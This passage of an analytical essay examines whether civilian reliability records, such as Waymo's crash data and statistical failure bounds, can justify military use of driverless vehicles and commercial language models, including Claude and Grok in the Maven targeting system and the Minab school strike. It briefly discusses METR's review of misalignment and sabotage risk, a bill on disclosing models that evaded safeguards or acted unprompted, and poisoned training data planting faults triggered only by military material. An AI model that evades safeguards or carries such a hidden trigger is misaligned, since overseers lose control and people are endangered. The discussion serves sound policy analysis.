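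A crash rate also leaves out dangerous mistakes that do not end in a crash. In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November it issued two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The repeated trouble with closed freeways suggests the June recall had not fully solved the problem.

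These faults would matter more to an army than to a taxi company, because a military vehicle might meet a closed road and an officer's raised hand at every checkpoint, while a taxi meets them only occasionally. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) uses Koopman and Widen's term "risk subsidy" for cases where a system's good overall record makes up for unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions.

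In unusual situations, the software in Waymo's cars can also contact a human agent for information about the scene. Waymo says that an independent audit found the cars to be autonomous by the industry's standards. For an army, the dependence on a connection matters more than whether the cars count as autonomous. Waymo's good record comes from the cars, the agents and the mobile network together, and an enemy could cut off the agents by jamming the network.

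The record also cannot show how safe driverless cars are in general. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable crash rates for them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) calculated rates for San Francisco using the mileage that Cruise and Waymo had reported to a California regulator. It found that Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi business, had a higher crash rate than Waymo.

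Insurers already face a civilian version of the transfer problem, because they have to set a price when Waymo enters a new city. The standard method gives the city's own claims a weight of

Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the amount of driving there, and K is larger when chance variation is large compared with real differences between cities. The remaining weight goes to the average across all cities. In Jang's study of insurance pricing, which used 648 crashes and 116 million miles, the weights for four cities where Waymo already operated were only 0.12 to 0.46. A new city has no miles, so its weight is zero, and the price depends entirely on other places and on assumptions about how similar they are. With one common set of assumptions, the predicted range for a new city spanned several orders of magnitude, and Jang had to adopt a tighter one. Each software release can also change the risk.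 A war zone would start with no miles too, and it would resemble Phoenix far less than Boston does.

### Cummings's argument from cars to weapons

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, thinks that driverless cars should make armies more cautious. Mary Cummings is a former Navy fighter pilot and now an engineering professor at George Mason University. She argues that armed forces rarely disclose how their AI fails, so the best available evidence comes from driverless cars, which use the same kind of computer vision as many proposed weapons. She divides their crashes in California in 2023 into four groups:

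- Possible false detections (50 per cent), in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and the driver behind runs into it.
- Unexpected actions by others (33 per cent), which the car fails to anticipate or handle well.
- Missed detections (10 per cent), such as driving into a pole, a gate or a flooded road.
- Planning mistakes (7 per cent), in which the car detects its surroundings correctly but chooses a bad manoeuvre.

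Her main example of an unexpected action is a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her as well. The car then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but here it added to the pedestrian's injuries.

Cummings concludes that neural networks match patterns in their training data and perform poorly in uncertain situations. She also says that developers did not anticipate the two largest groups of crashes, which appeared only when the cars drove on real roads. An army that tested weapons only in simulation could miss similar failures.

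She considers generative AI an even worse choice for weapons, arguing that it invents facts, reasons poorly about space and cannot check its own work. She charts systems by how much harm they could do and how unpredictable their output is, and places generative AI in weapons in the most dangerous corner. She wants governments to build physical test ranges and agree on common test methods. She does not call for a ban on AI in weapons, because the same technology has so many civilian uses.

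### Shares of crashes and crashes per mile

The first half of this argument is weak because Cummings's percentages are shares of crashes, so they don't show how often the cars crash. If a company eliminated every other kind of crash, the share in which another driver hit its car from behind would rise to 100 per cent, even if the number of those crashes stayed the same.

Similarly, in the IIHS data, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in a two-vehicle collision in 13 of Waymo's 64 crashes, or 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Although Waymo's share was higher, its rate per mile was 40 per cent lower. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 0.26 times per million miles and of a human-driven car 0.43 times. The estimated difference is imprecise because Waymo had only 13 such crashes. The 95 per cent confidence interval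 for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, which just includes no difference.

A collision from behind is also weak evidence that the software detected something that wasn't there, since the car may have braked for a real pedestrian. Cummings calls these cases "possible" false detections but then discusses them under the heading of hallucinations. Jang's study of crash types found no sign that abrupt braking was causing extra collisions. The automated car was stationary at impact in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars. This is also a weak test, because a car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

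Figures from 2023 may also reflect Cruise's record more than that of the cars on the road in 2026. Cummings does not give the number of crashes or break them down by company. In the IIHS study, Cruise and Waymo together had 54 driverless crashes in 2023 that people might have reported to the police, and 38 of them were Cruise's. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October.

Her evidence about generative AI is out of date. She writes that it achieves at best 53 per cent accuracy in spatial reasoning, but the figure comes from a 2023 paper about text-to-image models. Her evidence on route planning concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the papers she cites on mathematics date from 2024. Current models are far better at mathematics and planning. They could still be unsuitable for weapons, but showing this would require testing them on the tasks the weapon has to perform.

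Cummings's case for physical testing holds despite these objections. The 2026 recalls support it, because the faults with closed freeways and hand signals emerged on real roads, after Waymo had already driven more than a hundred million miles. She is also right that weapons may move too fast for the kind of remote help driverless cars receive. But neither the crash shares nor the crash rates measure anything like target selection.

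### How far a clean record stretches

The value of a driving record in new conditions is partly a matter of arithmetic. Engineers call each occasion on which a system must respond correctly a demand. Suppose a system has handled n demands without a failure, and that the demands are independent, so the result of one does not affect the others. If the probability of failure on each demand is q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

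(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If q were any higher, there would be less than a 1 in 20 chance of seeing such a long run without a failure.

A hypothetical delivery vehicle has handled 3 million demands in civilian traffic without failing. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3 divided by 3 million, or 1 in a million demands. An army wants to use it on supply runs, where it would face a different mix of situations.

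| Class of situation | Civilian share (w) | Clean civilian demands | Military share (v) | v/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 99.9% | 2,997,000 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Someone directing traffic by hand | 0.1% | 3,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Obstacle placed by an enemy | 0% | 0 | 5% | No limit |

The vehicle has handled only 3,000 hand signals, so the upper bound on its failure rate for them is 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Hand signals make up a fifth of the military demands, so they could cause a failure in up to 1 in 5,000 of all military demands. This is 200 times the civilian bound, which matches the ratio of hand signals' military share to their civilian share. As long as every class of demand has appeared in civilian use, the overall bound grows by at most a factor equal to the largest such ratio for any class.

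Ordinary traffic needs no separate allowance, because the 3 million successes limit how many failures could remain undetected across all the classes combined. In the worst case, all of those failures are in the hand-signal class, which leaves none for ordinary traffic.

The enemy's obstacles are a much bigger problem because the vehicle has never met one. The civilian record doesn't rule out the vehicle failing at every one of them, so they could raise the probability of failure by as much as 5 percentage points. The upper bound on the overall probability of failure is then about 5.02 per cent, or roughly 1 in 20. Another 10 million demands in ordinary traffic without a failure would barely lower it.

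A few hundred well-chosen tests would help far more. If the vehicle got past realistic obstacles 750 times without a failure, the bound for that class would be 3 in 750, or 1 in 250. Since the class makes up only 5 per cent of demands, it could then cause failures in at most 1 in 5,000 of all demands. This equals the limit for hand signals, and the overall bound would return to 1 in 5,000.

Waymo's record includes failures, so the 3/n rule, which assumes none, does not apply to it directly. The ratio of shares still applies: if the failure rate within each class stays the same, a change in the mix can multiply the overall rate by at most the largest v/w, where v is a class's new share and w is its old share.

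### The more careful version

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) give this calculation a firmer basis in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. They had in mind systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Such a system must respond to several kinds of incident, and engineers may test it with a different mix of incidents from the one it will face in use.

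The method looks for the worst set of failure probabilities that is still compatible with a clean test record. An exact answer has no simple general formula, so Bishop and Povyakalo use a slightly pessimistic approximation. At 95 per cent confidence, it requires that

q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + … ≤ 3

where each q is the failure probability in one class and each n is the number of clean tests in that class. The 3 works like a budget. The worst case spends it first on the class with the fewest tests for its share of future demands. If that class has at least three clean tests, the overall bound is

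3 × the largest value of (future share ÷ number of clean tests)

Bishop and Povyakalo interpret a change in the mix of demands as a loss of relevant tests. If the army has not yet added the enemy's obstacles, the 200-fold increase for hand signals leaves 15,000 of the invented vehicle's 3 million civilian demands relevant. Dividing three by 15,000 gives the same 1 in 5,000.

The paper's example has 3,000 tests without a failure, spread across five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the future mix of classes matches the tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the rarest class is 10 percentage points more common than expected, the true bound rises about fortyfold, to 1 in 25. Another researcher's earlier formula would have put it at about 1 in 480, which is dangerously low. Adding 300 tests in the rarest class reduces the bound to a little over twice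 its original value, and adding 300 in every class returns it to about 1 in 1,000.

The calculation still depends on assumptions. The general safety standard IEC 61508, as Bishop and Povyakalo summarise it, sets five conditions for this kind of statistical testing:

1. The mix of tests matches the mix of demands in real use.
2. Test results are independent.
3. There is an adequate way to detect failures.
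4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. None of the tests fails.

The method relaxes only the first assumption. The others are realistic for a reactor's protection system, because the software starts from the same state each time and every simulated incident should trigger a shutdown. For the Sizewell B power station in Britain, engineers simulated 5,000 incidents to support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000.

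Independence is much harder to justify for a fleet whose vehicles share every software fault, as the Yorktown's terminals did. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier findings that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. Their method lets an assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, including evidence from use elsewhere, and then calculates the worst result consistent with those beliefs. The method is useful when prior evidence is incomplete, but it does not show what a new environment contains.

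### "Proven in use"

Safety standards also have rules for relying on a product's history. Under IEC 61508, an engineer can argue that a component is "proven in use" instead of producing all the usual evidence about how it was developed. The engineer has to document the operating history of that specific version and show that the earlier conditions were the same as the new ones, or close enough. Where they differ, further analysis or testing has to cover the difference. The history counts only if people could reliably detect and report failures.

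The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, adds numerical targets. For the most safety-critical functions, the history has to show, with 70 per cent confidence, fewer than one relevant incident per billion hours. At that confidence the 3 in the earlier formula becomes 1.2, so a record without incidents has to cover 1.2 billion hours. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 miles an hour, their 271.3 million miles would take about 14 million hours, roughly 1 per cent of the requirement. Those hours are also spread over many software releases. Braun and colleagues also observe that automated driving lacks the experience needed for proven-in-use arguments.

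The strength of such an argument would depend heavily on what an army used the technology for. If it bought an unmodified Waymo to carry staff around a base in Phoenix, the taxi record would be highly relevant, even if it fell short of the formal target. Most of that record would no longer apply if the army put the same software in a combat vehicle.

### When an enemy chooses the situations

All these calculations assume that each class has a fixed share of demands and a fixed failure rate, even if neither is known exactly, but an enemy can change both. If attackers learn that hand signals confuse the invented vehicle, they can have someone signal to it on every trip. If every demand were a hand signal, the bound would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000.

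Even that would be too optimistic, because the 3,000 successes involved gestures that ordinary people happened to make. An enemy can choose a gesture because it causes a failure, and the average success rate on ordinary gestures is a poor guide to how the system will handle that one.

Braun and colleagues separate three kinds of risk in defence systems: unintended harm from the system, intended harm to an attacker, and harm from the external threat. Civilian safety standards mainly address unintended harm. The researchers consider the risk from external threats extremely hard to calculate, because defenders see only part of the threat and have to predict what other people will do.

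Testing can still help if it includes people who are trying to defeat the vehicle. These testers can measure how long it takes to find a trick that works, how many vehicles the trick affects and how quickly the maker can fix the flaw. The results would not give a probability of failure in war, but they would help a commander decide where to use the vehicle and what support it needs.

### Kodiak's work for the US Army

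Kodiak, a Californian company, develops software that drives long-haul lorries. In December 2022 it won a two-year agreement worth $49.9 million to adapt that software for the US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, which was developing uncrewed vehicles for reconnaissance and other dangerous missions. A year later Kodiak presented a Ford F-150 pickup that it had converted into a test vehicle.

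The agreement came through the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that pays commercial companies to adapt their technology and demonstrate it in prototypes. Kodiak's system had to handle rough terrain and unreliable satellite positioning, and soldiers had to be able to take over remotely. Kodiak's commercial record could help it win the work, but lorries on motorways seldom meet these conditions, so the Army still required the prototype to show that the software could drive off-road.

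A demonstration shows that a vehicle can do something, but measuring how often it fails takes many more runs. The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sets out a way to identify hazards and reduce risks throughout a system's life. According to Braun and colleagues, the procuring authority then has to accept whatever risk remains. For a vehicle like Kodiak's, the authority would need results for each important type of terrain and for driving under jamming, with enough runs in each to put a useful bound on the failure rate. Motorway miles could provide the evidence for stretches of paved road.

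## Commercial language models in military use

Waymo can count its miles and crashes, but nobody keeps a comparable count of uses and errors for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, translate and summarise. Civilians use them so widely that developers hear about many faults quickly. But a wrong answer can look like a right one, and plenty of users never notice the mistake. Armed forces are therefore adopting products their staff already know and like, with much less evidence of how often those products make mistakes on any particular military task.

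### The 30-day criterion

On 9 January the Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memo to senior leaders. It wants to use frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) "within 30 days of public release". The ability to meet this deadline must be "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. The department argues that AI improves so fast that forces should not be working with models that are months or years old.

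The same memo lists testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

The memo still provides for testing. It calls for units to try AI in the field, report back within days and get improved versions quickly, much as Ukrainian crews did with drones. This approach suits tasks in which failures do little harm and are easy to notice. But the memo also says that future funding will depend mainly on how much staff use an AI system and how it affects missions. The effect on missions could show whether a system works. Usage is a weaker measure because it mostly reflects whether people like the system, and people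 can rely heavily on one that is often wrong.

A month of civilian use can be informative. A popular model may answer billions of questions in that time, far more than any military trial could include. But the mix of questions differs from that in military use, and people detect few of the errors. For most military work, a chatbot's first month would therefore fall well short of the "proven in use" standards that engineers apply to components, and the record starts over with the next model.

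Kane and Chaudhry (2026) accept in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon needed to remove many of its old barriers, but argue that it has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it and assigned no funding to it. The memorandum also called for deploying new models within about a month. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

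In HalluLens, a 2025 test of how often language models make things up, leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, and some invented details about non-existent things up to 94 per cent of the time. These rates are a poor guide to the models available now. The wide range is more relevant, because it shows how poorly one model's score predicts another's, and how poorly a score on one kind of question predicts a score on another.

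### GenAI.mil and security approval

The Pentagon gives ordinary staff access to commercial models mainly through GenAI.mil, a platform it unveiled in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, until a dispute with the company over limits on the model's use.

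The announcement of ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, promised "a familiar commercial experience". Familiarity saves training time, as it did on the Yorktown, where young sailors already knew Windows. It also means staff arrive with habits and expectations from using ChatGPT at home.

All three products have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorisation for systems that handle sensitive but unclassified data. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing. That testing matters because a leak could expose troop movements, but an Impact Level only describes how safely a computing environment stores and processes data. A model that met every requirement could still give inaccurate answers, for example about a lorry's fuel consumption.

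The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including chores such as travel forms. Civilian experience is a reasonable guide to much of this work, because civilian offices do very similar things and a clerk can check a form before sending it. It is a weaker guide to planning logistics for a contested port, even though staff would use the same tool.

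### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The best-documented combat use of a commercial language model began on 28 February 2026, when the United States attacked Iran in Operation Epic Fury. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Palantir added the language model Claude to the system in late 2024. Project Maven started in 2017 as an attempt to find possible targets in drone video with image-recognition software. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the current system combines radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture, and can recommend which unit should attack a target and with what weapon.

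CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists image detection, target management and generative AI (AI that produces text or images) as separate capabilities of Maven, so evidence about one does not carry over to another. For example, Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Those figures describe older image recognition and do not measure Claude's performance.

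The military used language models on a new scale in Iran. It struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that peak daily use of Maven's generative AI rose by 4,425 per cent, to about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The article estimates that 80,000 very heavy users of a civilian chatbot would use roughly as many. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use produced.

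Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Washington Post, in a passage reproduced by OODA Loop, cites three people familiar with the system who said Maven helped find and prioritise targets in real time. According to The Decoder's summary of the Post's report, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Kane and Chaudhry go further and credit Claude, working through Maven, with generating and prioritising roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists.

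Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as a target list. People might disagree, for example, about whether the term covers sites that analysts had already entered in a database and a language model only sorted and ranked. Anthropic also had a reputation to protect. The safest conclusion is that planners used Claude heavily within a targeting system, and that the public does not know which decisions its output changed.

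A court case in June 2026 showed how easily a system's results can be used to recommend one of its components. The Justice Department was defending gas turbines at a data centre owned by xAI, Grok's developer, against an environmental lawsuit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stated under oath that Grok was in use within Maven and that Maven had enabled forces to attack 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to the Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. The department's motion, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes, credited the same 2,000 strikes to Grok itself. Neither account includes how many of the targets hit were what planners believed them to be.

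Success in Iran has helped Maven spread. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a program of record, which brings stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By September, staff were finding uses for it in supply chains, force readiness and budgeting, as Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports. Here trust is transferring from one military use to another, but success in planning air strikes is no better evidence that a system will budget well than success in office work is that it will plan air strikes well.

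### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, while later American reports put the number of children killed at about 120. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command, which ran the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

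In early reporting on the error, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* drew the same conclusion from its sources. The main failure was outdated intelligence. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

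That reporting, from September 2026, added AI to the list of causes. Pentagon investigators found that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* attributes the cause to Palantir's AI in its headline, but its summary lists the AI as one contributing factor alongside faulty intelligence and old images.

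CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be right. The platform may have contained a warning that a file was old, while some staff assumed that Maven would detect any errors in the file.

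No published evidence shows that Claude, or any other language model, chose the school as a target. The investigators found misplaced confidence in the wider system. Some staff seem to have believed that Maven performed a check that its maker says it never promised. A product's reliability record cannot help when buyer and seller disagree about what the product is supposed to do.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that after the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes so that the system could flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building was civilian. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so Palantir's other customers cannot learn much from it.

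### Israel's use of American models

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that by March 2024 the Israeli military's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had reached nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which staff could then cross-check with Israel's targeting systems. Those systems include Lavender and Gospel, which the military developed itself, so their errors are not evidence about American models.

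The officer described errors in machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. One Arabic word can mean either a payment or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. In one case the software used the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed it at first. People discussing a payment could have ended up on a target list, but the officer happened to be there and caught the mistake. In another case, the only incriminating item in several people's files was a spreadsheet called "finals", which turned out to be an exam list naming at least 1,000 school students.

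These are one officer's recollections, and they do not establish which company's model made the translation error or whether similar mistakes led to a strike. The Israeli military said that analysts and senior officers independently examine the targets its AI systems help identify. But the payment example shows how an ordinary ambiguity can become dangerous. A traveller given the wrong meaning would probably notice the mistake as the conversation continued, whereas an analyst reading a stranger's intercepted call may have little else to check the translation against.

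Civilian researchers had already found a related fault in transcription. In 2024 Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and colleagues reported that about 1 per cent of the transcripts they obtained from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, contained phrases or sentences nobody had spoken. An army could have learned of the fault from this civilian research. The Associated Press raised the same problem in its report on Israel. A 1 per cent error rate might be acceptable for subtitles, but an army that transcribed a million calls could produce 10,000 transcripts with invented speech.

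Microsoft could enforce its rules because it ran the service, but only once it knew that someone might be breaking them. In September 2025 it cut off certain cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had previously said that it could not see its customers' content.

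### Chinese military use

Developers have far less control over open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them privately. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a military chatbot designed to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised. Like the volunteers who develop the ArduPilot autopilot, Meta could not recall software that others had already downloaded.

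Since then, Chinese forces have turned to models from domestic companies. The South China Morning Post reported in early 2025 that military hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's open-weight model to suggest treatments to doctors. In October 2025 Reuters described army procurement notices that named DeepSeek. It also described a military vehicle from the state-owned company Norinco that reportedly used the model to drive itself in support of combat units.

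Procurement notices and company brochures show what an army wants and what suppliers hope to sell, but they are poor evidence of what soldiers use and even worse evidence of how well it works. China publishes even less about military failures than the United States does, so the lack of reported Chinese errors is weak evidence that few occurred. Still, American officials can reasonably argue that slower adoption by the Pentagon would not stop other armies from adopting the same kind of technology.

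### What civilian safety evidence could carry over

The leading developers publish more safety evidence than most software companies. They usually release a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran. These typically cover the model's abilities, its willingness to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and signs of deception or other unwanted behaviour. Some developers also publish risk reports, which argue that the remaining danger from their models is acceptable. Much of this is useful to an army, which also wants to know whether a model deceives its users.

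Outside review of this evidence is rarer. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on material that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

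The review came out about three months after the date the claim applied to. An army that fields models within 30 days would often have to decide before such a review was published.

METR was also assessing the risk of deliberate sabotage, which is a different question from the one a targeting officer would ask. A model that posed no such risk could still confuse a payment with a grenade launcher. Military versions such as ChatGPT Mil and the "Grok Gov Model" may also have different instructions, safeguards or connections to data from the public versions. Where they do, somebody has to show that the published results still apply.

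### Who checks inside the government

The Pentagon has reduced its capacity to fill these gaps. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth argued that the office had duplicated work done elsewhere and taken on tasks the law did not require. The office keeps its legal duties but has fewer people to carry them out as the number of AI products rises. In May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list of frontier AI suppliers for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

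The Pentagon also cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database, according to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. It then developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Fewer investigators and worse records would make it harder to count the failures that matter most, including any that AI helped cause.

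A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would give the Pentagon more information from the developers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main requirements for companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million:

- They would report thefts of model files and other national security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them.
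- They would report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material.
- They would disclose past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took autonomous actions that nobody had prompted.
- They would certify at least every 90 days that the information they had supplied was still accurate and complete.

The proposed *Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act* would bring something like civilian incident reporting into defence contracts, and its 90-day certificate suits products that change often. But the bill deals mainly with security, as its title suggests. The reports would come from the companies, which may never learn how their models performed on a classified network. Its listed requirements would not make anyone measure how often a model mistranslates an intercepted call.

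### The argument for adopting models early

The best argument for moving quickly is that ordinary use reveals faults that no test team would think of. Millions of people ask chatbots strange questions in dozens of languages, and some deliberately try to make them misbehave. Researchers outside the military, for example, caught Whisper inventing speech. A military that waited to build its own model would lose this scrutiny and might end up with a worse product.

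Delay can also be harmful. *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025), by a former Army officer and defence official, describes logistics software that worked on paper but failed in the field, and radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated. Plummer fears that AI will fail in the same way unless the people who use it decide whether it is trustworthy. The Minab case offers some support for the wider argument against delay. The old way of sharing intelligence left a school there on a list of military sites for years, and software that compared the list with recent satellite images might have caught the error.

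Plummer's article proposes formally assessing operators' trust in an AI system before it goes into production, alongside operational and security testing. It suggests asking whether the system works with poor communications, reduces mental effort, connects easily with other equipment and fails gracefully. These are good questions, but none directly addresses how often the system's answers are correct. Operators are much less likely to notice a fluent mistranslation from a language they don't speak than an overheated radio, so their trust is weaker evidence of a language model's reliability than of a radio's.

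### Khlaaf and Myers West on weakened thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West think this approach begins with the wrong step. They argue that society has to decide how much risk it will accept before anyone can test whether a system is safe enough. They take this from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that technical experts should estimate risks, but that in a democracy others should decide which risks to accept.

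Safety engineers can express such a decision as a number. One common scale, safety integrity levels (SILs), limits how often a protective system may fail when it has to act. The first two columns below come from Khlaaf and Myers West. The third applies the 3/n rule from the discussion of driverless cars to the highest failure rate in each band, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Level | Permitted failures per demand | Clean, representative trials needed |
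|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A chatbot that drafts travel forms does not need a safety integrity level (SIL). But if an army relied on a model to prevent attacks on schools, it could choose a SIL and work out how much testing it would take to show that the model met it. The January memo compares the risk of delay with the risk of imperfect alignment but gives no limit for either.

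Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have instead filled the gap with looser ideas of safety. Under their safety frameworks, developers assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities or might undermine human control. The frameworks use phrases such as "large-scale catastrophe" without defining them precisely. The researchers think the Pentagon did the same. Its Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI, adopted the capabilities approach and was then replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

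They also see a danger in sharing models between civilian and military users, because someone who corrupts a commercial model's training data could plant a fault in the military version as well. Mass use might not expose the fault, because an attacker could design it to appear only in response to military material. This limits the argument from civilian scrutiny, which works best against faults that ordinary users will encounter.

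Their argument in April 2025 that technologists were taking decisions that belonged to democratic institutions is less convincing, because an elected administration has since openly chosen to accept more risk, and Congress can overrule it. That hardly answers their complaint that nobody has set a measurable limit.

They also reject average human performance as the standard for AI, on the grounds that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This matters because a fault in a model can repeat across thousands of files, while a tired analyst may misread one. But a commander still has to choose between the analyst, the model and some combination of the two, and can't choose sensibly without comparing them. Stanley defends the combination, arguing that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. The Pentagon could test that claim by giving two groups of analysts old intelligence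 files with known errors, letting one group use a model, and counting the errors each group missed.

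## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

Anthropic and the Pentagon spent most of 2026 fighting over who decides what an army may do with an AI model. Anthropic thought its Claude models were not reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon, and its military contracts ruled out that use. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. The dispute tests whether restrictions based on a developer's judgement of its own product can bind a military buyer.

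### From classified networks to a blacklist

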